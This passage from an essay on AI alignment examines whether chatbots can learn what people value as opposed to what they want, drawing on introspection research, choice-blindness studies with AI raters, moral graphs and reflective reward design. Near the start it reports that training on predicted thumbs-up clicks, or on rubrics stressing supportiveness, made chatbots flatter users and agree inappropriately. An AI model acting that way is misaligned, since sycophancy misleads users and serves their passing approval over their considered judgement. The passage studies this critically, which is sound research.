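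*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat system in production, reaches a more cautious conclusion. The developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, and the predictions largely agreed with their ordinary reward model. But users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so training on predicted clicks encouraged flattery. Users also clicked when they got a full answer but not when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, which favoured long answers over useful questions. The developers stopped using the predictions as a direct reward and now use them as one of several scores for ranking sample answers. OpenAI also kept user feedback, but after the withdrawn update it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to holding back a model over such concerns even when user trials look good.

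Developers can also replace the rater with another language model that compares or grades answers using a written rubric. Smart and colleagues found so many papers doing this that they added a question about it to their review. Such a judge doesn't get tired or flattered, but its rubric can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a small model with rubrics that either stressed or played down qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that stressed them. The researchers had selected qualities likely to have this effect, and qualities chosen at random pushed the model in either direction. A choice made by such a judge expresses no rater's want or judgement. At most, it could express the valuing of whoever wrote "supportive" into the rubric, and she may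 never have meant the chatbot to tell Mara she deserves another hour of videos.

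## Can people say what they value?

Mara could tell the chatbot that she doesn't think she deserves another hour of videos. On Street's account, valuing is a judgement, so asking people what they value looks like the best method available. A sincere statement expresses the judgement, while a click or a viewing log is at best a distant effect of it. Mara can also disown a habit by saying "I watch these every night and I wish I didn't", which a record of 27 evenings out of 30 can't show. She can talk about situations she has never been in, such as what should happen to her savings if she falls into a coma. When Jahn and Beck's Barak was at his most depressed, a sincere sentence was almost the only evidence left that he valued his partnership.

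This evidence is only as good as the question, though, and a person may answer the right question without knowing the answer.

### Four questions that sound alike

Suppose it is eleven at night and Mara has an early shift tomorrow. Her sister has left a message asking her to call back, but it isn't urgent. An app could ask Mara four questions and get a different honest answer to each.

| Question | Mara's answer | What the answer reports |
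|---|---|---|
| What do you want to do now? | Watch another video | The pull she feels |
| What would you choose to do? | Ring my sister | A prediction of her own behaviour |
| What do you think you have most reason to do? | Go to sleep | A judgement about reasons |
| What do you wish you wanted to do? | Read my novel | A desire about her desires |

She would ring her sister because she hates feeling guilty, although she thinks the call could wait until tomorrow. She wishes the novel tempted her the way the videos do, but she knows she ought to sleep tonight.

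Street would look to the third answer and Lewis to the fourth. Even the third answer gives only a verdict, so to learn what she values, the app would have to ask what she thinks counts for and against each option.

Surveys seldom separate these questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, asked participants to pick the answer they would prefer to receive. A participant could reasonably take this to mean the answer she would enjoy, the one she would choose, or the one she would judge more useful. Khambatta and colleagues asked what people would "ideally" want to read, which falls somewhere between Mara's third and fourth questions.

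"Why?" is a different question again. If a friend asks Mara why she was up until one, she could say what counted in favour of staying up, which was not much, or what caused her to stay up, which was having her phone on her pillow. The word "reason" covers both, as it did for the driver who braked late. Most of the psychological evidence against self-knowledge is about causes.

### Invented explanations

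In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, almost every shopper denied that it had mattered.

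Nisbett and Wilson think people who seem to be looking inward to explain a choice are often just working out what would plausibly cause it. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising pairs like this raised the average frequency of the expected answer (in this case Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

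If people explain themselves by applying general theories about causes, an outsider should be able to give equally good explanations. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which observers, given only a bare description, gave almost the same account of what had influenced people's judgements as the people themselves did. For three of the four judgements, including how much participants liked someone, neither account corresponded much to the actual influences. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest treating a report as showing real awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed observer's guess.

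*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people could report fairly accurately how they weighed the attributes of their options. Participants made 100 choices between, for example, two homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers used a computer model to estimate the same weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and could earn money by being accurate, described the weights less accurately than the participant did. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the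 correlations fell only slightly when the researchers excluded these participants.

Morris and colleagues partly blame the older, more pessimistic results on methods that assumed everyone weighs every attribute, which only 40% of their own participants did. But both sets of findings can be right. Morris and colleagues listed sensible considerations and asked how much each had counted, whereas the shoppers had responded to something nobody would regard as a reason for liking stockings. People may know fairly well which considerations they are weighing and still miss much of what else influences them.

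This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask people what they value, since a person who values something sees certain considerations as reasons. But a consideration can influence someone's choices without her seeing it as a reason. Mara could accurately report that she picks videos because they are short, while judging that she has no reason to watch any of them.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

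In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 such rounds, or 13%. Including swaps they reported later, they detected no more than 26%. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the ones they had. Some gave reasons that fitted only the swapped face, such as dark hair when the woman they had originally chosen was blonde. Others described their original choice, praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

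Some people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real, and that people hadn't just been afraid to say something odd was going on. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured people's pupils during the task and found evidence that some people do notice a swap without reporting it.

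Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people rating AI answers notice when their choice is switched. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Four times per worker, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected answer labeled as the one the worker had selected. Workers objected in only 18 of these 200 cases (9%). One worker had picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain the name "morning star". When shown the other answer, which contained factual errors, this worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

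According to Wu, the results challenge the assumption that raters' preferences reflect stable inner states. The evidence against that assumption is weaker than the 9% suggests. In 69 cases, the worker's justification matched her original choice, and in 71 it was too vague to match either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Only 42 justifications, or 21%, clearly drew on the swapped answer. Language models did most of this sorting. The page also showed one answer at a time, so workers had to compare unfamiliar text with their memory of an answer they had just read. People may notice more swaps when the opinions matter to them. Wu reports that in an earlier study of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time, though they also defended reversed positions on contested issues.

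Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work, so a rater's click still records a real choice, but the written reasons look doubtful. A company that asks raters to explain their choices to learn what they value could collect many explanations that the raters came up with afterwards to fit whatever was on the screen. Training a system to apply those explanations to new cases would be risky.

### Asking again

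If a statement reports something a person values, she should usually say the same thing next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients *should* receive the only available kidney. The word "should" matters, because they did not ask whom the participant would give it to. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included the same six cases twice, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

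People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three easy cases, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time in the three cases that divided participants. So if a survey asked about one of these hard cases only once, about one in seven or eight of the answers it recorded would be ones the person usually rejects. Only five people never changed an answer. The changes don't seem to come from carelessness, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones.

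A person can change her answer without changing her values. In one hard case, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney, while patient B would gain 20 years and had waited three. Suppose a participant gives one point for every five years of life gained and one for every year of waiting, and ignores the patients' other details. Both patients then score 7, so she may choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday. In one of the easy cases, one patient scores 9 and the other 4 under the same weights, so she would almost always choose the first.

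As this would predict, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants switched more often when their own estimated weights put the two patients closer together. But when the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed, on average, on only about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. The figure was about 89% for an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, so having little data per session explains part of the disagreement. The rest could arise because people's weights shift from day to day, or because they apply steady weights unreliably.

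A system that stores only the verdict in a close case is storing a nearly random answer. It would learn more by asking people how much waiting time and years of life each matter, as some interview methods do. Raters of chatbot answers are also inconsistent on close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the study tested models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better".

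Sometimes there may be no attitude behind an answer. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several issues were only weakly related over time, as if many of them had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that data for training chatbots contain them too. Mara might set a slider labelled "personal growth" to 80 only because she has to move it to get past the settings page.

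When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters' answers therefore leaned in a particular direction rather than cancelling out. This doesn't show whose verdicts were better. A rater who is torn between two things she values may also look inconsistent, so a company that drops inconsistent raters may lose some of the people who thought hardest about the question.

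Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, it stays the same when the question is reworded, it predicts what the person does, and it fits the person's related attitudes. Mara's craving for the next video could easily show all four. Her judgement that she should be asleep would not predict what she does on most nights. The signs can help show whether a person has an attitude, but a system that kept only answers with all four could discard what Mara values and keep the desire she disowns.

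### Answers that look good, and people who don't live up to them

People also adjust their answers to make a good impression, which psychologists call social desirability bias. If Mara shares the account with her sister, she may write that she wants to read more because her sister will see it. Nisbett and Wilson tried to give participants in most of their studies little pride to protect, so vanity probably doesn't explain what the shoppers said about the stockings. People are far more tempted to make themselves look good when asked about their values. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey researchers have found that people without an opinion will answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

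Social pressure can make people deny what they value as well as claim respectable values. A boy whose friends laugh at ballet may say he doesn't care about it, though he practises every evening. Someone who wants to look good may still be telling the truth, since Mara might write the same sentence if nobody else could read it. A system could ask her in private, let her say that she doesn't know, and treat her sentence as stronger evidence of what she values if it stays the same.

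One could also compare what people say they value with what they do, but a gap between the two is hard to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson review experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present. Participants persistently denied that the other witnesses had influenced them. When the experiments were described to other people, they also predicted that the presence of other witnesses would not affect their own behaviour.

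Suppose a man says that he values helping strangers, but stays in his chair with five other people while someone in the next room seems to be having a seizure. He may have said it to look good, or he may have been repeating a norm he never embraced. But he may also have meant it. Perhaps he saw reason to help, but the presence of the others held him back in a way that he didn't notice and wouldn't accept as an excuse. If he is appalled when he learns how much they affected him, that is some evidence that he was sincere. A system that discounted every statement a person failed to live up to would conclude from his inaction that he doesn't value helping. It would again be learning from behaviour, which causes the problems seen in Mara's case.

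### Reporting a value and forming one

A false explanation of one choice needn't cast doubt on a standing value. Suppose Mara takes the right-hand one of two identical copies of a novel and says its cover was in better condition. She is wrong about why she took that copy, but she still values reading. Nisbett and Wilson similarly accept that a person knows her own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does, but they doubt her knowledge of the processes that produced them. A system could therefore believe Mara when she says reading matters to her, and ignore her explanation about the cover.

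This reply is weaker if people find out what they value by observing themselves. A man might conclude that he must care about politics because he reads so much about it. His statement would then summarize his reading history, and if he reads political news mostly out of compulsion, it would repeat the error a system would make by learning from his clicks. A designer who treated the statement and the clicks as independent evidence would be counting the same evidence twice.

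Giving reasons may also create an attitude. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that people like a swapped-in option more within seconds of the swap. Wu cites a study in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had a free choice. Their opinions moved towards the essay's position, and they then reported having held the new opinion a week earlier.

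For Street, a judgement isn't suspect just because a question prompted it. Mara may never have thought about whether her branch library should stay open until she was asked in a survey. If she then sees reason to keep it open, and this fits with the other things she values, the judgement is as much hers as any other. A judgement that depends on a card trick is more fragile, because it rests partly on the false belief that she had already chosen this option. She might give it up once she learned of the trick.

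A company that learns from people's statements therefore has some influence over what it learns. If its app asks "What do you love about short videos?", the question might leave Mara a little fonder of them, and the company could then use her answer to justify showing her more. The company could record the date and the wording of the question with each answer, ask again weeks later in different words, and show her what it had concluded so that she could correct it. By then, an explanation she had made up on the spot would probably look unfamiliar to her. But an opinion that the question created could persist, and she might sincerely remember always having held it. Asking her again wouldn't reveal this, so she would have to know how the question had been put to her and decide whether she still agreed with her answer.

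## Which methods try to learn valuings directly?

Mara can't check every guess an app makes about her evenings, even though she can check her answer to one survey question if she remembers the wording. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the difference between valuing and wanting into their methods, by changing either the model of the user or the questions they ask.

### An impulsive system and a reflective one

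Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform with the host of a party. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may love them and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. To represent this conflict, they model each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it, while "System 2" looks ahead. They treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

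Suppose Mara opens her video app. After each video there is a probability q that System 2 wants another, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) videos. While it wants them, each video is worth v to her and costs W, which is what she would have got from doing something else. Once System 2 has had enough, further videos are worth nothing but still cost W. She may not be able to stop, though. With probability p, a video appeals to System 1, and she then watches the next one without deciding to. The model's name for p is "moreishness", and it adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos to an average session. If she opens the app, then on average

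$$\text{videos watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The table sets v at 3 and W at 1.

| | q | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A user with no impulse to continue | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Mara, if the videos become more moreish | 0.75 | 0.9 | 4 | 13 | −1 |

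The first two users watch equally long on average, but one benefits four times as much. In the third row, System 2 predicts that a visit would leave Mara worse off, so she doesn't open the app. If a company kept making its videos more moreish, her sessions would lengthen to 12 videos, where she would gain nothing from them, and then she would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform varies only moreishness, the setting that keeps people watching longest leaves them with no benefit.

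Long sessions can also be bad for users when no impulse is involved. A padded twelve-part course on fixing a tap will keep people watching longer than one good five-minute video, even if they calmly decide to watch every part. A system looking for disowned desires would find none in this case.

The platform can't recover System 2's preferences from session lengths alone, because it can't tell the first two rows of the table apart. Maximising viewing time would still serve users almost as well as possible if none of the videos were very moreish and all were about equally valuable, but a company would need another source to know this. The simplest is a survey asking people how long they want to spend on the app. If Mara says four videos and watches eight, the four extra videos imply that p is 0.8. If she could also rate her net benefit in the same units, the company could work out v.

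Surveys about satisfaction after each session would also help. With Mara's numbers, her expected benefit rises with the length of the session up to about 16 videos, because a longer session is partly a sign that she wanted more that night. Beyond 16 it falls, because the extra length is mostly a sign that she couldn't stop. A company that found this pattern could conclude that its videos were both valuable and hard to stop watching. It could also insert break reminders, which should shorten sessions a lot if the videos are very moreish and much less if they aren't (though a user might also leave because the reminder annoyed her).

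Platforms collect far more clicks than survey answers. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural signals, especially where there are many of them, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. A system that pooled the two kinds of data would therefore give more weight to these reactions (System 1) than to deliberate judgments (System 2).

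The model can separate the two systems only because its designers decided beforehand which one represents what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and this one fits Mara's case. But System 2 predicts what a visit will bring and chooses accordingly, without judging reasons in Street's sense. An addict may do the same when he plans his week around seeing his dealer. Mara may have wanted the four videos because she thinks they are worth watching, or merely because she expected to enjoy them. The model also represents everything else she could do with her evening by a single number, W, so even a perfect fit wouldn't reveal that she values reading. The model does capture one sign of valuing, which is how much of something a person would choose in advance.

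### Asking what people pay attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed an interview that tries to get past the slogans people offer when asked about their values. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing, other than purely instrumental ones. Suppose you are picking a restaurant where you can catch up with an old friend. You check that it is open, and you look for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation. The first criterion is purely instrumental, while the second reflects something you cherish. Klingefjord and colleagues then define a value more exactly as a set of things a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice, when she considers paying attention to them part of living well.

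Each participant in their study picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as how to deal with a 10-year-old son who won't do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. She said what the chatbot should consider when answering. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then interviewed her. If she offered a rule or a slogan, it might ask what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask about a time when she had lived by the value, or about somebody she admired for it and what that person would pay attention to. After checking that the things she would pay attention to were more than means to an end, it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of those things. She could edit the card until she was happy with it.

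People who started with very different views could produce cards that others found easy to respect. For example, someone might first say that a chatbot should tell a Christian girl considering an abortion to follow her religious leader. One card from the study is instead about whether the chatbot can help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

The participants next compared cards. Each read three stories, written by GPT-4, about a person who used to choose by one card and now chooses by another, and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another if somebody who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, either because the first makes clear what was important about the second or because it balances that with something else. When a majority agreed that the change had made the person wiser, the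 researchers drew an arrow from the old card to the new one. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

They ranked the cards with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. Suppose three cards about the homework are called Obedience, Curiosity and Understanding. Most people think Curiosity is wiser than Obedience, and most think Understanding is wiser than Curiosity. Curiosity and Understanding each have one arrow pointing to them, so counting arrows would leave them tied. Under PageRank's usual settings, each card here scores 0.15 plus 85% of the score of any card that points to it. Obedience scores 0.15, Curiosity 0.28 and Understanding 0.39. Understanding ranks highest because it improves on a card that was itself an improvement, although nobody has compared it with Obedience.

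The researchers tried this with a sample of 500 Americans that matched the country in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and those who had opened with a slogan felt this as often as the rest. When the researchers showed people where their card was placed, next to one that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise, 89% considered its position fair.

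Some of the other results are harder to interpret. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ordering as more people took part, but fell slightly in the ordering by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as some evidence that the method brings out expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, though it is only one value on one question. They also found that people were as willing to apply cards written for a different question as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2% of the times they saw one). They took this to show that the values generalise, but it might equally show that some cards are broad enough to suit almost any situation.

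### How close the cards come to Street

People can pay attention to something without valuing it. Scanlon used this kind of attention to explain what a *desire* is, with the example of a computer enthusiast who keeps noticing the features of new machines. At one in the morning, Mara pays attention to how short and funny the next video looks. So the second half of the definition, about living well, is what separates values from desires. Mara would say that noticing how soon the next video starts is no part of living well, though she might say that noticing whether a novel has changed her mind about someone is.

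If she answers in this way, she comes close to judging that she has reason to read. The card also lists the considerations that count for her, which pairwise comparisons lose because they record only the verdict. It leaves out purely instrumental judgements, such as that she has reason to put the phone in the kitchen, but a system could derive many of these from her values and the facts, as with the trip to Rome.

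However, the participants were saying what a chatbot should consider when it advises a stranger, not what they consider in their own lives. Someone could sincerely want the chatbot to mention wise friends and relatives but never consult any herself. The interviewer's questions about participants' own past choices partly correct for this. Klingefjord and colleagues also recognise that the best values for a person in some role, such as a therapist, may not be the best for a machine in the same role.

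The moral graph is further from Street's theory than the cards are. On her view, Mara should replace one value with another only if the change withstands scrutiny from Mara's other judgements, and a vote among strangers can't settle whether it does. A participant can think it fair that another card ranks above hers without adopting that card. If Caligula took part, the interviewer could in principle write a card listing the signs of fear he looks for in his victims, and Caligula could truthfully say that noticing them was part of living well. Everyone else might vote for a different card, but on the Humean view his would still be the source of his reasons. A company with hundreds of millions of users may have good grounds for training its chatbot on the graph instead, but those grounds concern what other people can accept and don't make the graph a record of what Caligula, or anyone else,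 values.

People may also have accepted cards and stories because GPT-4 wrote them well. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted it to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. The cards could have a similar problem. Most of the workers in Wu's experiment didn't object when the page misreported which answer they had picked, so a participant's approval of a card that a fluent interviewer drafted for her is fairly weak evidence that it expresses what she values. Researchers could test this by giving some people a card from somebody else's interview and seeing how many of them felt well represented.

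The study did not train a chatbot on the graph. For later training, the paper proposes that human raters or a language model could grade a chatbot's answers against the highest-ranked card for each moment in a conversation.

### Talking it over with a program

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, worked on a smaller problem and built a working reward model for each person. They showed 21 people from the University of Waterloo a simple animated world in which four characters each own a quarter of an orchard. A blue character picks apples, sometimes in other characters' quarters. Participants judged whether it was behaving respectfully.

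The system grouped similar recorded episodes and picked a typical one from each group. The participant labelled these episodes and explained her labels. A language model, GPT-3.5, then listed features she might be relying on and others she might consider. She replied, and if her idea of respect had changed, she could go through the episodes again.

Next, the system selected the episode with the most uncertain label. It measured uncertainty as one minus the gap between the probabilities it gave to the two labels. An episode with a 55% probability of being respectful and a 45% probability of being disrespectful would score 0.9, while one at 95% and 5% would score 0.1, so the system's next question to her would be about the first. From then on, the language model labelled new episodes by reading the whole conversation, so the conversation took the place of the fitted scores in an ordinary reward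 model.

To test the system, participants labelled 50 more episodes. The system was right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used explained examples but no reflective dialogue reached 59%, as did a small neural network trained on 30 labels from the same person without explanations. A network trained on everyone's labels together did no better than guessing, because people meant different things by "respectful". One participant cared only about whether the blue character stayed in its own quarter, while three others used seven features each.

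In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The dialogue again improved accuracy, from 53% to 65%, though with so few people the true gain could be from 4 to 27 points. But in this study, the small networks reached 79% with 30 labels per person. Explanations seem to help most when there are few examples and people disagree about what matters. If the only aim is to predict verdicts on which people largely agree, many labels can produce more accurate predictions.

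Prediction isn't the only aim. A network that predicts someone's choices in accidents stores no reason for any of them, but the transcript might show that she prioritises pedestrians who are crossing legally, and she could read it and object to something. This is close to what a Humean constructivist needs, especially in the second study, where people judged what the car *should* do. The orchard study is less direct, because someone can sort respectful from disrespectful behaviour without valuing respect.

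The dialogue could also have created some of the views it recorded. In interviews afterwards, several participants in the orchard study said that the program's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect, although only 7 of the 21 people in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second went through the examples again, which alone would suggest that few changed their minds. Participants labelled the test episodes after the dialogue. Suppose the program asks a woman whether it matters that the blue character picks up litter before taking any apples. She had never thought of this, decides that it does matter, and uses it in labelling the test episodes. The system then looks more accurate partly because it suggested a criterion she used.

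For Street, such a criterion is fine if it fits the woman's other judgments. Blair and colleagues welcome the change too, since they think people construct their preferences through reflection and don't simply look them up. But the test can't distinguish a program that helped her say what she already valued from one that talked her into something. If she had labelled some episodes before the dialogue and some a month later, the researchers could have seen whether her judgments changed and whether the change lasted. The language models in this study and the moral graph study are much weaker than current ones. A newer model would probably ask better questions, but it might also be better at talking people into things.

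### Richer ways to write a value down

Interviews produce transcripts and cards, and an AI system needs some way to represent what is in them. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to the two most common ways. An ordering of options, they argue, can reflect addiction or social pressure as easily as values, and it never records why someone prefers one thing to another. A plain sentence such as "be helpful" can express a reason, but it has no structure that tells a system what helpfulness consists of or when something else matters more. They call for "thick models of value", which would record how a person's values support one another and what would count as an improvement in them. (The group includes the three people behind the moral graph and Tan Zhi-Xuan, the first author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.)

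The difference would become apparent when Mara's circumstances change. An ordering of her weeknight preferences might put sleep first, then a chapter of her novel, then videos. A thicker record would show that she wants to sleep by midnight so that she can cope with her early shift, and that she values reading for its own sake. If her employer moves her to afternoons, the ordering implies nothing about the new situation, but the thicker record implies that she now has less reason to stop reading at midnight and no more reason than before to watch videos.

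Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone should say. They describe several kinds of rule such a grammar could have. One could allow only criteria that a person considers part of living well, as the moral graph does. Another could count a norm only if a community actually accepts it in practice. A third could select considerations that remain good across many people and situations, as honesty tends to. A fourth could allow a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by explaining when to be honest and when to be tactful.

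They also have a good reply to people who would rather just collect preferences without a theory of values. Nobody can ask about every possible pair of options, so researchers have to choose. To find out whether someone values integrity, they have to ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind or keeping a promise would mean giving something up, and choosing those cases requires some idea of what integrity is. Even a supposedly neutral survey therefore relies on an unstated theory of values.

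A Humean constructivist would still object to excluding some of the things the grammar is meant to exclude. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. But a Humean can't use most people's recognition as the test. A man who has spent thirty years compiling a complete history of his town's bus timetables may value this more than anything else, and his reasons don't depend on whether most people think it worthwhile. Tastes also need to be treated differently from addictions, since a system that ignored Mara's liking for dry humour would recommend worse books.

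Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and list few implementations. Their main example is the moral graph. They also cite simulated agents that learn a group's norms by noticing behaviour that individual desires don't explain. They would like to see assistants that don't exist yet, such as one that responds to a user's interest in healthy living by finding out whether she cares about enjoying movement or about her test results. More ambitiously, they imagine intermediaries that would bargain with AI companies on behalf of thousands of users and pay according to how well those users' lives went by their own standards. They leave open whether values collected in this structured way can reliably guide an AI agent in ways users would endorse, which is the question that matters most for Mara.

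*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise proposes a research direction. Smart and colleagues recommend that researchers look to psychology and anthropology, but propose no method of their own. One theory they mention, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, treats values as beliefs that are closely linked to emotions and help people choose what to do. This view is closer to Scheffler's account of valuing than to Street's.

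Their review also suggests that this kind of work is rare. They classed the treatment of values as thick in 3% of the 94 papers and thin in 66%. These figures are rough, since pairs of reviewers agreed on this question only about 53% of the time. If experts who have just read the same paper often disagree about whether its account of values is thick, engineers may find it hard to build systems that are reliably thicker.

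### What developers write down

The largest chatbot companies mostly rely on written text. Edelman and colleagues classify both Anthropic's constitutional method and OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, as values expressed in plain text. In the original constitutional method, as Klingefjord and colleagues describe it, a language model uses a short list of principles to compare answers, and developers train the chatbot on those comparisons. The principles are reasons of a sort, but the comparisons include only the model's picks, without the reasons for them.

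A company can write into such a document that the chatbot should serve users' long-term interests, or do what they would endorse on reflection. For a Humean constructivist, this is a much better target than approval because it refers to the judgements that survive a person's own scrutiny. But the chatbot can't work out from this instruction alone what any particular person would endorse. Edelman and colleagues discuss a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told only to be helpful could hand them over, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Adding "on reflection" favours the explanation if the student values learning the subject. If he needs a certificate for a job unrelated to the exam, he might endorse getting the answers even after careful thought. The chatbot would then need some other ground for refusing, such as fairness to the other students.

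So a chatbot can meet a standard of this kind only as well as its evidence about the user allows. Measuring its success would require users' considered judgements, not their first reactions. The tests companies have described check for particular failures, such as sycophancy or answers that take over a user's decisions. A chatbot could avoid both and still give Mara advice she would reject after thinking about it.

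Outsiders have had little evidence for judging Anthropic's constitutional method. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose the company's models for access to its archives because Anthropic claimed the method was value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated it.

Researchers could test for valuings directly by going back to people later. They could show Mara two answers from a conversation she had a month ago, one of which she received at the time, without saying which. After learning what had happened since, including how she had slept, she would say which answer she had more reason to want and why. Her verdict would be closer to a valuing than a thumbs-up at one in the morning would be. The test would still miss any false belief she held. It would also be slow and expensive, so a company could run it on only a small share of conversations and would have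 to predict people's verdicts on the rest, probably from clicks.

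## Who decides which desires a person disowns?

A video company might predict what Mara would say about her late nights if she thought them over, and stop offering her videos after midnight. She has tapped "next" on most nights for a year, and the company would be setting those taps aside in favour of its own view of what she values. Economists have argued since the early 2000s about whether an outsider who does this can still claim to serve the person's own judgement.

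### Removing the mistakes from choices

The argument grew out of experiments in which people's choices depended on things that seem irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe one in which students valued a coffee mug. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Students who received the mug and then named a selling price valued it at $7.12. Having just been given a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it twice as much, but this doesn't show which price is the mistake.

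Many behavioural economists want to work out what people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes, and to judge policies by that. Hausman calls this "preference purification". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the word "nudge" popular, say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

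Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose discarding any choice made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, think or carry out her decision. In Mara's case, an economist might discard every choice she made after midnight. If she usually picked the novel before midnight, the economist would conclude that she prefers novels. But the economist has to decide beforehand that tiredness impairs her choices. A similar rule about sudden emotion would wrongly exclude Huckleberry Finn's decision to protect Jim.

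### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a rational agent inside each person. This agent has a preference between any two options, however they are presented, and ordinary psychology only gets in its way. Behavioural economists explain this interference in detail, but they offer no psychological explanation of how the agent forms its preferences, and Infante and colleagues know of no evidence for one.

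Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still find that nothing determines which matters more. If he then takes whichever is at the front because he feels inclined to, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover.

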